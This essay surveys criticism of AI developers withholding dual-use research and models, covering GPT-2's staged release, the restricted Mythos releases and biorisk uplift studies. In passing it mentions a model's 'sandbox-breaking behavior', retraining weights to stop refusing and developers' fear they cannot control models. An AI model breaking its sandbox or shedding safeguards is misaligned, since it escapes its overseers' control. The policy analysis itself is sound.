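# Criticism of restrictions on publishing dual-use AI research

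## What AI developers withhold and what critics object to

Dual-use research produces results that can be used for both good and harm. In artificial intelligence, the usual examples come from computer security and biology. A model that finds software flaws for people who repair them will also find them for attackers, and a model that helps a laboratory study viruses could in principle help someone make a more dangerous one. Since 2019, several leading developers, above all the American companies OpenAI and Anthropic, have withheld technical details or trained models, citing possible misuse as one reason. Critics have disputed these decisions from the start, for reasons that are not always consistent with each other.

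Governments often use "dual-use" more narrowly, for technology with military as well as civilian applications. If they come to classify powerful AI this way, controls like those on defence technology might follow, according to Nature's *Too dangerous to release* (2026), and a company's discretion would then matter less.

### What there is to disclose

A piece of AI work has several layers, and a developer can publish some while keeping others. They run roughly from the least to the most usable by a stranger:

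- The bare result, meaning the news that something is possible. Schneier on Security's *Mythos Sets the World on Edge* (2026) recounts one such result: Anthropic's model Claude Mythos Preview found a 27-year-old bug in the operating system OpenBSD. A rival learns from this that the effort pays off, and not much else.
- The method, meaning how the developers built and trained the system. A competent team with enough computing power can try to repeat it.
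- The data that went into training, which are often the slowest part to assemble.
- The code, which saves the engineering.
- The weights, the numbers that training produces and that fix how the model behaves. Whoever has them has the model, and can retrain it to stop refusing requests.
- A hosted service, which anyone with an account can use without skill or hardware.

A hosted service is the easiest form of release to use, but the developer keeps the model's weights (its trained parameters) and can refuse requests, watch for abuse or shut the service down. Open weights are harder to use, but anyone may download and run them, and the developer has none of these controls.

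Structured access means letting others use a model through a service the developer controls, without giving them the model itself. In *Structured access*, Shevlane (2022) argued that AI governance had to address this infrastructure as well as the older question of which information to share. He suggested a central repository, overseen by one body that would decide how access to each model should work and monitor compliance. The companies have so far run their own programmes instead. *The Malicious Use of Artificial Intelligence* (2018) had already proposed central services as a security measure, along with selective sharing among organisations that met standards of information security and ethics.

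In a staged release, the developer publishes smaller or weaker versions first and the full version later. This gives policymakers and users time to prepare. It also makes it harder for independent researchers to evaluate the system. According to *The State of AI Ethics Report (October 2020)*, the policy researcher Jessica Newman raised this objection about OpenAI's language model GPT-2.

Total openness was never quite the norm in AI research, even before these practices. *The tension between openness and prudence in AI research* (2019) points out that ordinary AI publication is often less open than it could be, and that researchers choose which results to promote and to whom. Respondents to *Ethics and Governance of Artificial Intelligence* (2021), a survey of machine-learning researchers, thought the field should encourage sharing but not require it. Those more familiar with AI safety were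 more likely to support review before publication.

Withholding a paper differs from withholding a model, though people use "publish" for both. Readers of a paper still need skill, money and time to turn its knowledge into a working system, but once it is out, nobody can restrict it to approved uses, and another group may soon reach the same finding. A model is a finished tool that people can use without knowing how it works, so more people could misuse it, but the developer can offer it through a service and later withdraw access. This difference also limits what any rule for developers can achieve. ARI, a group that advocates AI regulation, favours safety cases, in which a developer must argue from evidence that its system is safe, but concedes that they cannot govern research that spreads without passing through a developer.

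OpenAI sold public access to GPT-4 in 2023 but withheld its technical details. By contrast, Scientific American's *What is Mythos, Anthropic's unreleased AI model* (2026) reports that Anthropic issued a 245-page technical document about Mythos but kept the model from the public. In a purer case of withholding only the model, according to Mills (2026) in *Anthropic and OpenAI employees fear unreleased AI models are too unsafe*, an Anthropic mathematician used an unreleased version of Claude to present a proof of the Riemann hypothesis, a conjecture that had gone unproven for more than 150 years. Other mathematicians can check a proof without the model, but outsiders cannot check a claim about a model's dangers in the same way. So, as Nature notes, researchers without access to Mythos struggle to tell whether all of Anthropic's fears are well founded.

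### The main decisions since 2019

- February 2019: OpenAI released a cut-down version of GPT-2, citing fears of misuse, and Nature dates full access to that November.
- March 2023: OpenAI published its technical report on GPT-4 without the model's size, architecture, training data or training method, and cited both competition and safety.
- April 2025: The Financial Times reported that Google DeepMind, Google's AI laboratory, had tightened its internal review of papers and put a six-month embargo on strategically valuable work.
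- 7 April 2026: Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview and limited it to roughly 50 organisations under a defensive programme called Project Glasswing.
- A week later: OpenAI limited GPT-5.4-Cyber, a model for security work, to vetted researchers and organisations.
- 16 April 2026: OpenAI announced GPT-Rosalind, a life-sciences model, for "qualified customers" only, as Ostrovsky reported in *'Too Dangerous to Release' Is Becoming AI's New Normal* (2026), an article for TIME.
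- 9 June 2026: Anthropic released one model in two forms, *Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5* (2026), with safeguards for the public and with some of them lifted for a small group of defenders.
- 26 June 2026: OpenAI restricted its new model at the request of the Trump administration, according to AsiaOne's *OpenAI and Anthropic limit new AI models to Trump-approved customers* (2026).
- 5 November 2026: OpenAI gave GPT-6 Cyber to a small group of vetted customers after rating its cyber capabilities "Critical", the top level of its own scale, as reported in International Business Times' *OpenAI Releases GPT-6 Cyber to Vetted Security Teams* (2026).

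Anthropic's release of 9 November 2026 shows how fine-grained the practice has become. In *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026), the company again describes a single underlying model, with Fable open to everyone and Mythos open to organisations that apply through a verification programme. According to Help Net Security's *Claude Mythos 5.2 arrives with stronger bug hunting and less sandbox-breaking behavior* (2026), Fable's filters block penetration testing (trial break-ins), the writing of exploits and most biology research, and an older model answers those requests instead. Anthropic says that Fable 5.2 blocked about 55% fewer requests in early testing than its predecessor and that its safeguards are just as robust. The public can use the model but not all of its functions, and the restrictions change with each version.

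Mills describes a debate at Anthropic and OpenAI over whether to go further and stop releasing frontier models (the most capable ones) to the public, using them only internally. Part of the worry is that the developers cannot control the models. Withholding a model does much less to address that problem than to prevent misuse by outsiders. "Keeping a model internal doesn't make it safe," an Anthropic spokesperson told Mills.

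### The case for withholding

A developer that delays releasing a model's weights can still release them later, but it cannot recall them once others have copies. When nobody is sure how dangerous a model is, this favours delay, provided that someone uses the time to learn more about the risks or repair flaws. The argument is strongest for papers and open weights. It is weaker for a hosted service, which the company can withdraw, although it cannot undo harm already done through the service. Delay can also cause irreversible harm if an attacker finds a flaw before it is repaired.

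Who gets access also matters. If a million people download a model and all but ten use it well, the release can still do more harm than good if any one of the ten could use it to start an epidemic. This argument is strong for pathogens but much weaker for fake product reviews, where a single abuser can do little damage.

The philosophers Nick Bostrom, Thomas Douglas and Anders Sandberg argued in 2016 that a harmful finding is more likely to be published when more groups can decide to publish it, a problem they called the unilateralist's curse. Suppose *n* research groups have the same finding and publishing it would do net harm, so its true value *V* is below zero. Each group *i* sees only an estimate, *V* + *eᵢ*, where *eᵢ* is its own error, and publishes if the estimate is above zero. The finding stays private only if every group's estimate is zero or less, so the group with the highest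 estimate decides the outcome for all of them.

If each of *n* groups independently has a probability *p* of making that mistake, the chance that at least one publishes is 1 − (1 − *p*)ⁿ. With *p* at 10%, the chance is 10% for one group, about 41% for five and about 65% for ten, even if no group is reckless or acts in bad faith. Bostrom and his co-authors concluded that a group in this position should give weight to what the others think and hold back more readily than its own judgement suggests.

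Real laboratories read the same literature and share many assumptions, so their errors are correlated and the true figures are lower. The reasoning also assumes that the finding is in fact harmful. Where *V* is positive, the same mechanism gets a useful result published even when most of those who have it are too cautious to publish. A company that withholds a finding on its own also achieves little if nine others have the same finding and one of them is more optimistic about publishing it. If anything, the argument supports a common rule over each firm's private policy. Several of Ostrovsky's interviewees, including Peter Wildeford of the AI Policy Network, an advocacy group, wanted the government to set such a rule. However, the Stimson Center's *We Can’t Let the Mythos Moment Consolidate AI Power* (2026) notes concerns that officials could use government review to discipline companies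 they dislike.

### Five separate objections

Critics of withholding make at least five different claims, each of which could be true even if the others were false. They often make these claims together, and evidence for one is then mistaken for evidence for another.

One claim is that the danger is not real. This could be true even if all the critics' other claims were false, for example if a company sincerely but wrongly feared a model and withheld it at little loss to anyone. Yann LeCun, for years the chief AI scientist at Meta, comes closest to holding this as a general position. In 2024 he dismissed talk of AI as an existential threat as nonsense, though he was speaking about AI in general, not a particular paper or model. The two sceptics whom Scientific American interviewed about Mythos did not go so far, and both accepted that the model was a significant advance.

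Some critics accept that the danger is real but argue that a release adds little to it. Marginal risk is the harm a release adds beyond what existing tools and sources already make possible. For example, a model might explain a dangerous laboratory procedure very well, but if a would-be poisoner lacks the practical skill to carry it out, withholding the model barely reduces the danger he poses. Peter Swire, who teaches cybersecurity at the Georgia Institute of Technology, reported that many professors in his field considered Mythos "pretty much more of the same". Ciaran Martin, a former head of the UK's National Cyber Security Centre, took a milder view, calling it a big deal but unlikely to end the world. People tend to quote the two together, but Martin's view allows that the threat is new even if it has been overstated.

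Withholding a model may not stop attackers, who might steal it, make the same discovery themselves or use another model good enough for the task. Even so, if the model greatly increases the danger, publishing it could make things worse by giving it to everyone who could not have stolen it. OpenAI accepts a version of the claim that withholding has limited reach. "Cyber capabilities are going to diffuse," its spokesperson told Ostrovsky, who also cites an estimate by the research institute Epoch AI that open models have trailed proprietary ones by three to seven months. OpenAI concluded that defenders should have better tools sooner, which fits a restriction meant to buy time. According to The Vanguard USA's *OpenAI opens GPT-6 Cyber to Daybreak Red customers* (2026), however, some security researchers say that limits on the tier of OpenAI's programme meant for defenders put them at a disadvantage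 against attackers who run open-weight models with the guardrails removed.

Their complaint overlaps with the claim that openness helps defenders and science more than it helps attackers. A critic can make this claim while granting that the danger is real, that publication adds to it and that secrecy would work. Publishing a software flaw reveals it to intruders who would otherwise not have known about it, but it also lets every owner of the software repair it, and the second effect may be larger. Newman considered open information key to the field's progress. Shevlane and Dafoe (2020), in *The Offense-Defense Balance of Scientific Knowledge*, argue that the security balance has to be assessed case by case, and add that nobody can hold a laboratory to account unless outsiders can see what projects it is pursuing, which openness allows. Vasilios Mavroudis of the Alan Turing Institute in London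 told Nature that equal access to Mythos could help attackers first.

Critics also claim that developers' stated reasons hide commercial ones. *Report prepared by the Montreal AI Ethics Institute (MAIEI) on Publication Norms* (2020) warned that new release norms could become a loophole for suppressing inconvenient findings, and Fortune (2026) reported that some analysts attributed that spring's limited releases largely to marketing. They may be right, but it would not follow that the companies should have released anything they withheld, because a firm that sells a dangerous model only to fifty clients at a premium is still keeping it from everyone else. Motive does affect how far to trust a company's word when nobody else can test the model.

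Some of these claims conflict. A critic cannot hold both that the danger is imaginary and that it is real but has already spread. It is also hard to argue in the same article that a security model is hype and that defenders are exposed without it, because defenders lose little by not having a model that finds nothing new.

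## GPT-2 in 2019: the predicted harm and what followed

OpenAI made the oldest of these decisions more than seven years ago, so it is the easiest to check. On 14 February 2019 the company described GPT-2, a language model. Such a program learns to predict the next word of a text and can write by doing so repeatedly. The full version had 1.5 billion parameters and was trained on 8 million web pages. It wrote unusually coherent prose for its time, but OpenAI got a reasonable sample only about half the time on familiar subjects such as Brexit or Miley Cyrus, and the model could do badly on technical subjects.

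OpenAI's *Better language models and their implications* (2019) warned that people might use a system like GPT-2 to write misleading news articles, impersonate others online, mass-produce abusive or faked social media posts, and mass-produce spam and phishing messages (which trick people into giving up passwords or money). OpenAI therefore withheld the training data, the training code and the full model's weights. It published a technical paper, a much smaller model and the code for generating text with it.

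OpenAI called its decision to withhold the full model an experiment and said it was not sure the decision was right. It expected that some researchers could reproduce the model, but thought withholding it would limit who could do so at first and give the field time for discussion. The announcement set no date for releasing the full model, though OpenAI promised to discuss the strategy again in six months. In May the company adopted staged release and began sharing the two largest versions privately with partners. It released the full model on 5 November (Synced, 2019).

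| Date in 2019 | Parameters, as first given (and later) | What OpenAI published with the model |
|---|---|---|
| 14 February | 117 million (124 million) | Technical paper, code for generating text |
| May | 345 million (355 million) | Samples of output from all four sizes, part of the training text |
| August | 762 million (774 million) | Technical report, model agreement for sharing between organisations |
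| 5 November | 1.5 billion (1.558 billion) | A detector for GPT-2's text |

Aaron Gokaslan, who helped build a copy of GPT-2, said in Brown University's *Four years later, AI language dataset created by Brown graduate students* (2023) that OpenAI never released the training data or the training code, even in the last stage of the model's release.

### The critics

Anima Anandkumar, then director of machine-learning research at the chipmaker Nvidia, argued in a discussion reported by VentureBeat that February that the restriction hurt students and academics with the fewest resources and did little to stop malicious groups from rebuilding the model. "It's not going to help because there's already so much available in the open," she said, counting OpenAI's own paper and blog post among the available material. The cost and skill needed to rebuild the model became partly clear over the following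 months. Whether the harm to poorer researchers was justified depends on how much misuse the delay prevented, which is far harder to find out.

Zachary Lipton, a machine-learning researcher, objected mainly to the publicity. In a post that Zeus News copied, he called GPT-2 good but ordinary work, the kind dozens of laboratories might produce within a month or two, and asked what OpenAI achieved by holding it back. He thought the company had probably orchestrated the press coverage. But he had regarded machine-generated text of this kind as a risk to society since 2015, when he trained a network to fake product reviews in the style of particular reviewers.

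The Electronic Frontier Foundation, an American digital-rights group, took no position on whether OpenAI should have published the model. It criticised the company for listing general risks in bullet points without a rigorous assessment, and for giving access to a few journalists but not to academics. This left outsiders unable to study the dangers or work on defences, while newspapers wrote about a robot apocalypse. The group also rejected OpenAI's comparison with how security researchers disclose software flaws. It asked for full access for academics, and OpenAI's partnerships in May partly met that request.

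Hugh Zhang, an editor of The Gradient, an online magazine about AI, made a more theoretical case for release in its article *OpenAI: Please Open Source Your Language Model* (2019). He divided dangerous technologies into destructive ones, such as engineered viruses, and deceptive ones, such as photo editing. He argued that society has to restrict access to destructive technologies because knowing about a virus protects nobody from it, but that a deceptive tool loses most of its power once people know it exists. Stalin could fool people by erasing his enemies from photographs because few knew that photographs could be altered. Zhang wrote that society has come through thirty years of Photoshop more or less unharmed because nearly everyone now knows about it. On this view, the best protection against GPT-2 was to let everyone see what it could do. He would have accepted a short delay if OpenAI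 had committed to a release date.

Zhang also judged the model's text too incoherent for direct misuse. In OpenAI's featured sample, a news story about unicorns, the animals have one horn in the first sentence and four in the second. Alec Radford, one of GPT-2's creators, greatly weakened this argument by pointing out that Zhang had linked to the wrong page of samples. Zhang added a correction to his article, conceding that the raw output was much closer in quality to the hand-picked stories.

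### The defenders

Eric Zelikman, a Stanford student, replied to Zhang in The Gradient's *OpenAI Shouldn't Release Their Full Language Model* (2019). He worried less about single convincing fakes than about astroturfing, the practice of faking grassroots support. When the US Federal Communications Commission was deciding whether to end net neutrality, fake comments in favour of ending it could be recognised because nearly all of them followed the same few formats. A language model could easily word each one differently. Zelikman also thought fake news did not need to be coherent, since it only had to repeat roughly what the headline claimed.

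His reply shows a weakness in the Photoshop comparison. Someone who knows about photo editing can doubt a particular photograph, but knowing about fake comments doesn't help him tell whether ten thousand comments come from ten thousand people, and if he ignores them all, he ignores the real commenters too. Ryan Lowe, a doctoral student and former OpenAI intern, explained in *OpenAI's GPT-2* (2019) why the number of comments matters: people give weight to how many others seem to share a view, even when the view makes no sense. He expected automation to help governments that already paid thousands of writers, as well as smaller groups that could not afford to.

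Zelikman conceded much of the critics' case. He expected someone to put an equivalent model online within a few months, and he accepted that the companies and governments with the most to gain could build their own. He saw withholding as a way to give lawmakers some time and to let the field practise on a low-stakes case, though the practice would be the only benefit if lawmakers did not act.

In *Some thoughts on zero-day threats in AI, and OpenAI's GPT-2* (2019), Jeremy Howard, a co-founder of the research and teaching group fast.ai, estimated the cost of training a model like GPT-2. OpenAI's previous model had taken eight graphics processors a month to train. GPT-2 had about ten times as many parameters, so Howard assumed it would need eighty processors for a month. He estimated that renting ten servers at about $5,300 each would cost roughly $50,000, or perhaps twice that with trial and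 error. A patient group could instead buy eight processors and train the model in ten months for about $20,000.

Howard wrote "Frankly, I don't know" about whether OpenAI should release the model. He concluded from these sums that withholding it would allow at least a couple of months to prepare, which he valued. He also thought a bill of $100,000 would stop small organisations but not a foreign government that wanted to influence an election, and the only practical defence he could see was for many people to have the same tools.

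### Two students rebuild the model

By late August, Gokaslan and Vanya Cohen had trained a model of the full 1.5-billion-parameter size and put its weights online. Both had just finished master's degrees at Brown University and had no earlier experience of language modelling. *OpenGPT-2* (2019), by Gokaslan, Cohen and colleagues, describes how they gathered the web pages behind Reddit links with more than three upvotes, as OpenAI had done, then extracted the English text and removed near-duplicates and very short documents. Training cost about $50,000 at cloud prices, close to Howard's lower estimate, though Google provided the computing through a research programme.

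They compared their model with GPT-2 by perplexity, a standard measure of how well a model predicts text. For a text of *N* words,

perplexity = exp( −(1/*N*) Σ ln *pᵢ* ),

where *pᵢ* is the probability that the model gave to word *i* after the words before it. A perplexity of 10 corresponds to choosing among ten equally likely words each time, so lower is better. On most datasets the students' model scored about the same as GPT-2.

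This was good evidence for Anandkumar's second point. Two newcomers with ordinary academic connections had reproduced the model despite the cost and expertise required. However, they adapted the code and most of the settings of Grover, a similar model from the University of Washington and the Allen Institute for AI, and used a text encoder that OpenAI had released with its small models. Models with similar perplexity also don't necessarily write equally well. And the experiment provided no evidence about whether anyone wanted to misuse the model.

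The withheld details did slow down at least one capable person. Connor Leahy made a separate, less successful attempt to reproduce GPT-2, using at least as much hardware as OpenAI and following the published design as closely as he could. *Addendum* reports that his model's perplexity on LAMBADA, a test of predicting a word from a long passage, was 109.47, much worse than GPT-2's 8.63. He attributed this to differences in his training setup, some of them unavoidable because he did not have all of OpenAI's details. He thought his model was less dangerous than even the smallest GPT-2, and he decided not to release it.

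The critics had also expected a public copy sooner. Lipton spoke of a month or two, but the Brown model took about six. Private copies existed earlier. By August, OpenAI had talked to more than five groups that had replicated GPT-2, and none of them had published the full-sized model. For part of those six months, the model stayed off the internet because these groups chose not to publish it. That ended when one group decided to publish, as the unilateralist's curse would predict. Whether that was a bad outcome depends on whether the model was harmful. The Brown students thought it was helpful, arguing that large language models were the best means of detecting machine-written text and that defenders needed one.

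Later events gave the students' argument some support. The two had collected their dataset, OpenWebText, because OpenAI would not share its own. Facebook used OpenWebText in building a language model called RoBERTa, and that November OpenAI produced a detector for GPT-2's text based on RoBERTa, so the detector relied in part on the students' data. Later researchers also used the dataset heavily. According to Brown University, people downloaded it about 1.2 million times in February 2023 alone.

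### What OpenAI found in nine months

During the staged release, OpenAI and its partners studied whether people believed GPT-2's text, whether software could detect it and whether anyone was misusing it. They also examined the model's biases, and OpenAI included its own tests for gender, racial and religious bias in a document published with the full model.

Sarah Kreps and Miles McCain of Cornell University found that 72% of one group of readers judged GPT-2's news articles credible, compared with 83% for real articles from the New York Times. A person had picked some of the better samples, as a real propagandist would, so the figure reflects both the model's writing and a person's selection. In a later survey, readers rated the text's credibility from 0 to 10, giving the 355-million-parameter model 6.07, the 774-million model 6.72 and the full model 6.91.

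OpenAI gave the small gap between the last two ratings as a reason for releasing the full model. If credibility is the right measure, that reasoning is sound, but it also means that most of the added risk came with the 774-million model in August. OpenAI released that model even though it had cited the 72% figure that month as grounds for more caution. The ratings are also not very precise. According to the methods appendix of *All the News that's Fit to Fabricate* (2020), the survey tested the three models on three different dates, and its first stage had 125 people for each version of one story about North Korea. Differences in who answered on each date could account for some of the 0.19 gap. Readers who find a news story credible may also still ignore it. The survey did not cover the other harms on OpenAI's list, such as spam, which does not have to pass for a New York Times story.

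Detection went worse than OpenAI had hoped. Its detector identified about 95% of the full model's text, while in August the company had estimated that a working system would need 99.9% to 99.99%. At 95%, most of the text a detector flags could be human-written. Suppose a website receives a million comments, 1% of them machine-written, and the detector is right 95% of the time on both kinds. It would catch 9,500 of the 10,000 fakes but also flag 49,500 real comments, so about five in six flagged comments would be real. At 99.9% accuracy, fewer than one in ten would be. OpenAI concluded that detectors needed support from human judgement and from information about a text's source, such as account data.

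Terrorism researchers at the Middlebury Institute, a graduate school in California that partnered with OpenAI, retrained GPT-2 on white supremacist, Marxist, jihadist and anarchist writing. The resulting versions produced propaganda for each ideology. This showed that extremists could use the model, but in November OpenAI reported "no strong evidence of misuse so far". It had seen some discussion of using GPT-2 for spam and phishing, but no code, instructions or actual cases. It added that it could not be aware of every threat.

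Observers disagreed about the value of the staged release. In MIT Technology Review's *OpenAI has released the largest version yet of its fake-news-spewing AI* (2019), Peter Eckersley of the Partnership on AI, which counted OpenAI as a member, called it a useful experiment, while Cohen said that withholding the model had slowed research on countermeasures more than it had slowed replication. Chip Huyen, an engineer at Nvidia, saw little use in staged release for a model so easy to copy but thought it might set a useful precedent.

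### Was the warning wrong?

The lack of a disaster after OpenAI's warning about GPT-2 does not show that the warning was wrong. OpenAI wrote that people could use systems like GPT-2 in four harmful ways, but it did not estimate how many people would, how soon, or with what effect. The Middlebury test confirmed that such use was possible for propaganda, and a quiet period afterwards cannot refute that. The EFF's complaint about the missing risk assessment was therefore substantive, because without a number or a date, neither side could show that the other had been mistaken.

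A more definite forecast, that people would soon misuse GPT-2 on a large scale, can at least be tested against evidence. How much the lack of observed misuse counts against it depends on how likely anyone was to notice the misuse. For example, someone might give the forecast a 50% chance of being right. They might also assume that, if it was right, there was a 50% chance that the misuse began within OpenAI's nine months, and a 20% chance that OpenAI would then have seen it. Even if the forecast was right, the chance of seeing nothing would be 1 − 0.5 × 0.2, or 90%, so seeing nothing should lower their confidence only from 50% to about 47%. If the chance of misuse beginning in that period and the chance of OpenAI then seeing it were both 90%, their confidence should fall to about 16%.

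In 2019 the chance of noticing misuse of GPT-2 was probably low. Spam, fake comments and impersonation work only if nobody recognises them, OpenAI's detector was not good enough to find them in bulk, and a developer cannot watch what people do with weights they have downloaded. OpenAI's finding on misuse also covers only the smaller versions, because it was reported in the same post that released the full model. The 774-million-parameter version had then been out for less than three months.

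The nine-month delay may have helped prevent the predicted harm, but it probably did more to inform researchers than to protect the public. The partners' studies took place during those months and might not have happened otherwise. *The Gradient of Generative AI Release* (2023) says serious research on a model's social effects takes several weeks, months or sometimes years, so nine months was not absurd. But a delay prevents misuse only if somebody uses it to build a defence, and the main technical defence to come out of this one fell short of OpenAI's own standard. Anyone could also download the Brown model more than two months before OpenAI published the original.

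The best-supported explanation is that the harm came later, with better models. OpenAI wrote in November 2019 that misuse would become more likely as the output grew more reliable and coherent. In *Generative propaganda*, Morgan Wack and colleagues (2025) studied a propaganda site with ties to Russia before and after it started using AI writing tools. The site then published more articles on a wider range of subjects, and in a survey experiment the newer articles were about as persuasive as the old ones. This is close to what Lowe had expected, a gain in volume rather than in the quality of the propaganda. The study does not show how many people the site reached or whether it changed their minds.

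AI systems have since become much more persuasive. Hackenburg and colleagues (2026), in *AI systems out-persuade expert humans*, found that AI systems persuaded people better than champion debaters did and were nearly three times as effective as professional canvassers at raising real-money donations. This makes it hard to argue, as Zhang could in 2019, that machine-written text is too clumsy to do harm. It does not show that covert campaigns now succeed, because the experiments provided an audience that propagandists would have to find for themselves.

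These later results support the general worry about language models but do little to justify withholding GPT-2. Holding back one model for nine months could not have stopped people from using much stronger ones years later. Training a model like GPT-2 also kept getting cheaper. Willison (2024) noted in *28th May 2024* that anyone could by then train a model the size of the smallest GPT-2 in 90 minutes for $20.

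Jack Clark, who co-wrote the 2019 announcement and later co-founded Anthropic, came to see a danger in arguing from forecasts like his own. Willison (2024), in *3rd June 2024*, quotes him on the "big problem" of using imagined future risks of unknown severity to justify present policy. Clark also warned that governments rarely give back powers. He still stood by one recommendation from the announcement, that governments should track the effects and spread of AI more systematically. For GPT-2, that would have meant counting fake comments and spam both before and after February 2019.

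## Biological risk: how much a model or paper adds

Biological attacks are too rare for researchers to judge a model's effect on bioterrorism by counting attacks before and after its release. Researchers have instead compared how well people do biological tasks with and without a model. The results depend on who those people are and what other resources they have, and even more on whether they do the task on a computer or in a laboratory.

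### A test in six steps

Kapoor, Bommasani and colleagues (2024), in *On the Societal Impact of Open Foundation Models*, proposed a way to make such comparisons for models with open weights. They adapted it from threat modelling, which security specialists use to work out who might attack a computer system and how. Suppose someone claims that releasing a capable language model would help people without laboratory training produce a known dangerous virus. To support that claim, they would have to do six things:

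1. Identify the threat: who the attackers are, what resources they have and how they would use the model. A lone amateur and a state laboratory need very different help.
2. Establish the existing risk, meaning how far the same amateur would get with journals, textbooks and a search engine.
3. Describe the existing defences. For example, the US government has imposed new rules on ordering synthetic DNA, according to Homeland Security Newswire.
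4. Show what the release adds. This takes a comparison between people who have the open model and people who have only the internet, or only a closed model. Closed models are not a perfectly safe baseline either, since users sometimes get round their safeguards.
5. Ask how easily defences could adapt, perhaps through stricter checks on DNA orders.
6. State the uncertainties and assumptions, such as whether a result for this year's models will hold for next year's.

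Kapoor and his co-authors checked seven published studies of different kinds of misuse against these steps and found six incomplete. The biological study, by a group at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT), reported in 2023 that an open language model could give accurate information about viruses capable of causing a pandemic. It identified a threat and at least touched on defences, but did not address the existing risk, the added risk, the ease of new defences or its own assumptions. AI Snake Oil's *On the Societal Impact of Open Foundation Models*, a blog post about the Kapoor paper, calls the MIT study a cautionary tale because it made no comparison with web search. The MIT researchers later conceded that, without such a comparison, their paper did not show that current open models significantly raised the risk from non-experts. They still expected future models to do so.

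The test does not always favour openness. When Kapoor and colleagues applied it to fake sexual images of real people, they found that open models added considerable risk and that defences were weak.

Kapoor and his colleagues acknowledged that their test for added risk cannot weigh that risk against the benefits of a release or cover dangers that nobody has thought of. A study can also fail the test and still be right about the danger, which critics of withholding sometimes overlook. The review supports the claim that nobody had shown a large added risk, but not the stronger claim that the added risk is small. A developer needs to know whether the stronger claim is true before releasing weights, because it can never recall them.

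### Public information and practical skill

The anonymous blogger 1a3orn made an early and detailed version of the critics' case in *Propaganda or Science*, a 2023 review of a policy paper from the Centre for the Governance of AI. The paper argued that some highly capable models were too dangerous to release openly and gave biological weapons as one reason. 1a3orn followed up its citations on biological risk, asking whether a model could provide information that people could not easily get elsewhere, and whether a lack of information was what stopped people from making such weapons. With nuclear weapons, 1a3orn noted, the main obstacle is probably refined uranium, so governments can control the uranium without restricting physics textbooks.

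1a3orn thought none of the citations provided good evidence. The policy paper cited OpenAI's documentation as evidence that GPT-4 could re-engineer harmful compounds, but OpenAI was describing compounds that were publicly available online. Anthropic reported that experts had spent more than 150 hours probing its models. It concluded that a model without safeguards could help an attacker work faster than with the internet alone, and that this effect was probably small at the time but growing. It didn't publish the data behind this conclusion, so readers couldn't tell whether anyone had spent as long looking for the same facts online. 1a3orn accepted that such statements were some evidence but thought they were too weak to justify a ban.

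Semafor's *Why AI-assisted bioterrorism became a top concern for OpenAI and Anthropic* reported that some AI researchers shared the review. Specialists later made similar assessments. *The Reality of AI and Biorisk* (2024) concluded that the available scientific evidence did not support the popular concerns, and recommended studying every stage of developing and using a harmful agent. Lentzos, Littlewood and colleagues (2024) pointed to headlines that made sophisticated biological weapons seem within anyone's reach.

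AI companies use the first half of this argument themselves. In April 2026, biosecurity experts told the New York Times that chatbots had given them detailed advice on turning pathogens into weapons. Google, OpenAI and Anthropic replied that the answers reflected public information and did not enable real-world harm, according to SFist's *Scientists Say AI Chatbots Gave Them Advice on Creating Biological Weapons* (2026). One of the experts, the Stanford microbiologist David Relman, had a good answer. He said the chatbot he tested "was answering questions that I hadn't thought to ask it." A search engine is a poor substitute for a model when the user doesn't know what to search for.

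The second half of the argument is that building a bioweapon takes more than information. In *AI Can Help Plan a Bioweapon. Building One is Still Hard*, Olvera lists obstacles from obtaining materials to growing, testing and deploying an organism, and thinks AI substantially helps with only the first. She points out that a plan with seven steps, each with a 50% chance of success, works less than 1% of the time. A model that made one of those steps certain would only double that chance.

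Her calculation assumes that the attacker gets one attempt at each step. With three independent attempts at each, the chance of passing a step rises from 50% to 87.5%, and the chance of passing all seven rises to about 39%. Real attackers fall somewhere between these cases, because materials run out and repeated failures take time and may attract attention. A model that helped a little with every step would raise the attacker's chance of success more than one that solved a single step. Raising each step's chance from 50% to 60% makes success on the whole chain about 3.6 times as likely.

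Many critics think the hardest obstacle is tacit knowledge, the skill and judgement people acquire through practice and find hard to write down. In *The Myth of the “Tacit Knowledge” Barrier*, Jia, Bostock and Mak of SecureBio, a non-profit concerned with biological threats, argue that the term lumps together abilities that take very different amounts of time to learn. They estimate that a beginner learns basic manual techniques in days with supervision or weeks without it, and learns to follow a procedure reliably in weeks to months, but takes years to learn to diagnose a failure that no manual describes. They argue that the simplest route to misuse needs only the basic skills, and point to the 7,500 students, some still at school, who enter a biological engineering competition each year.

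Those students mostly have teachers and working laboratories, so they are weak evidence about someone working alone in secret. The distinction is still useful because it replaces a vague appeal to "good hands" with questions that an experiment can partly answer: how far do untrained people get by themselves in a few weeks, and does a model help them get further?

### From written plans to a laboratory

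The first controlled studies covered only planning. In January 2024 the RAND Corporation, an American research institute, published an exercise in which small teams playing attackers planned a biological attack. Some teams had a language model and the internet, and others had only the internet. Expert judges found no statistically significant difference in how workable the plans were. The same month, OpenAI reported a study in which 50 biologists with doctorates and 50 students answered questions about the stages of making a biological threat. Access to GPT-4 raised the accuracy of the biologists' answers by 0.88 points on a ten-point scale and the students' by 0.25, but neither gain was statistically significant.

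Critics could cite both as evidence that models added little to what people could find on the internet, although the models were much weaker than today's and a written plan does not show whether its author could carry it out. Companies kept running small studies of this kind. The Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Human uplift trials* (2025) describes an Anthropic trial in which groups of eight to ten people had up to two days to draft a plan, and lists no such trial for six other developers.

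In the summer of 2025, the non-profit Active Site ran a much larger trial in a working laboratory in Cambridge, Massachusetts. *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026) describes the trial. The 153 participants had little laboratory experience, and most were undergraduates. The researchers randomly assigned 77 of them to use the internet and the leading models from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI, without their usual safety filters. The other 76 had only the internet.

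The participants had 39 four-hour sessions over eight weeks. They worked alone on five tasks that together modelled the production of a virus from a known genetic sequence, using a harmless virus. They received goals but no instructions, chose their own materials from a list that included irrelevant ones, and could attempt each task as often as they liked. The staff who judged the results did not know which group each sample came from.

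The main measure was how many people completed the three core tasks, which were growing cells, assembling DNA and producing the virus. Four of the 77 people with models did so (5.2%), and five of the 76 without (6.6%). The difference is well within what chance would produce. Both figures were also far below what anyone had expected:

| Completing the core tasks | Internet only | With models |
|---|---|---|
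| Assumed when planning the trial | 18.8% | 40.4% |
| Predicted by experts and skilled forecasters | 12.0% | 27.0% |
| Observed | 6.6% | 5.2% |

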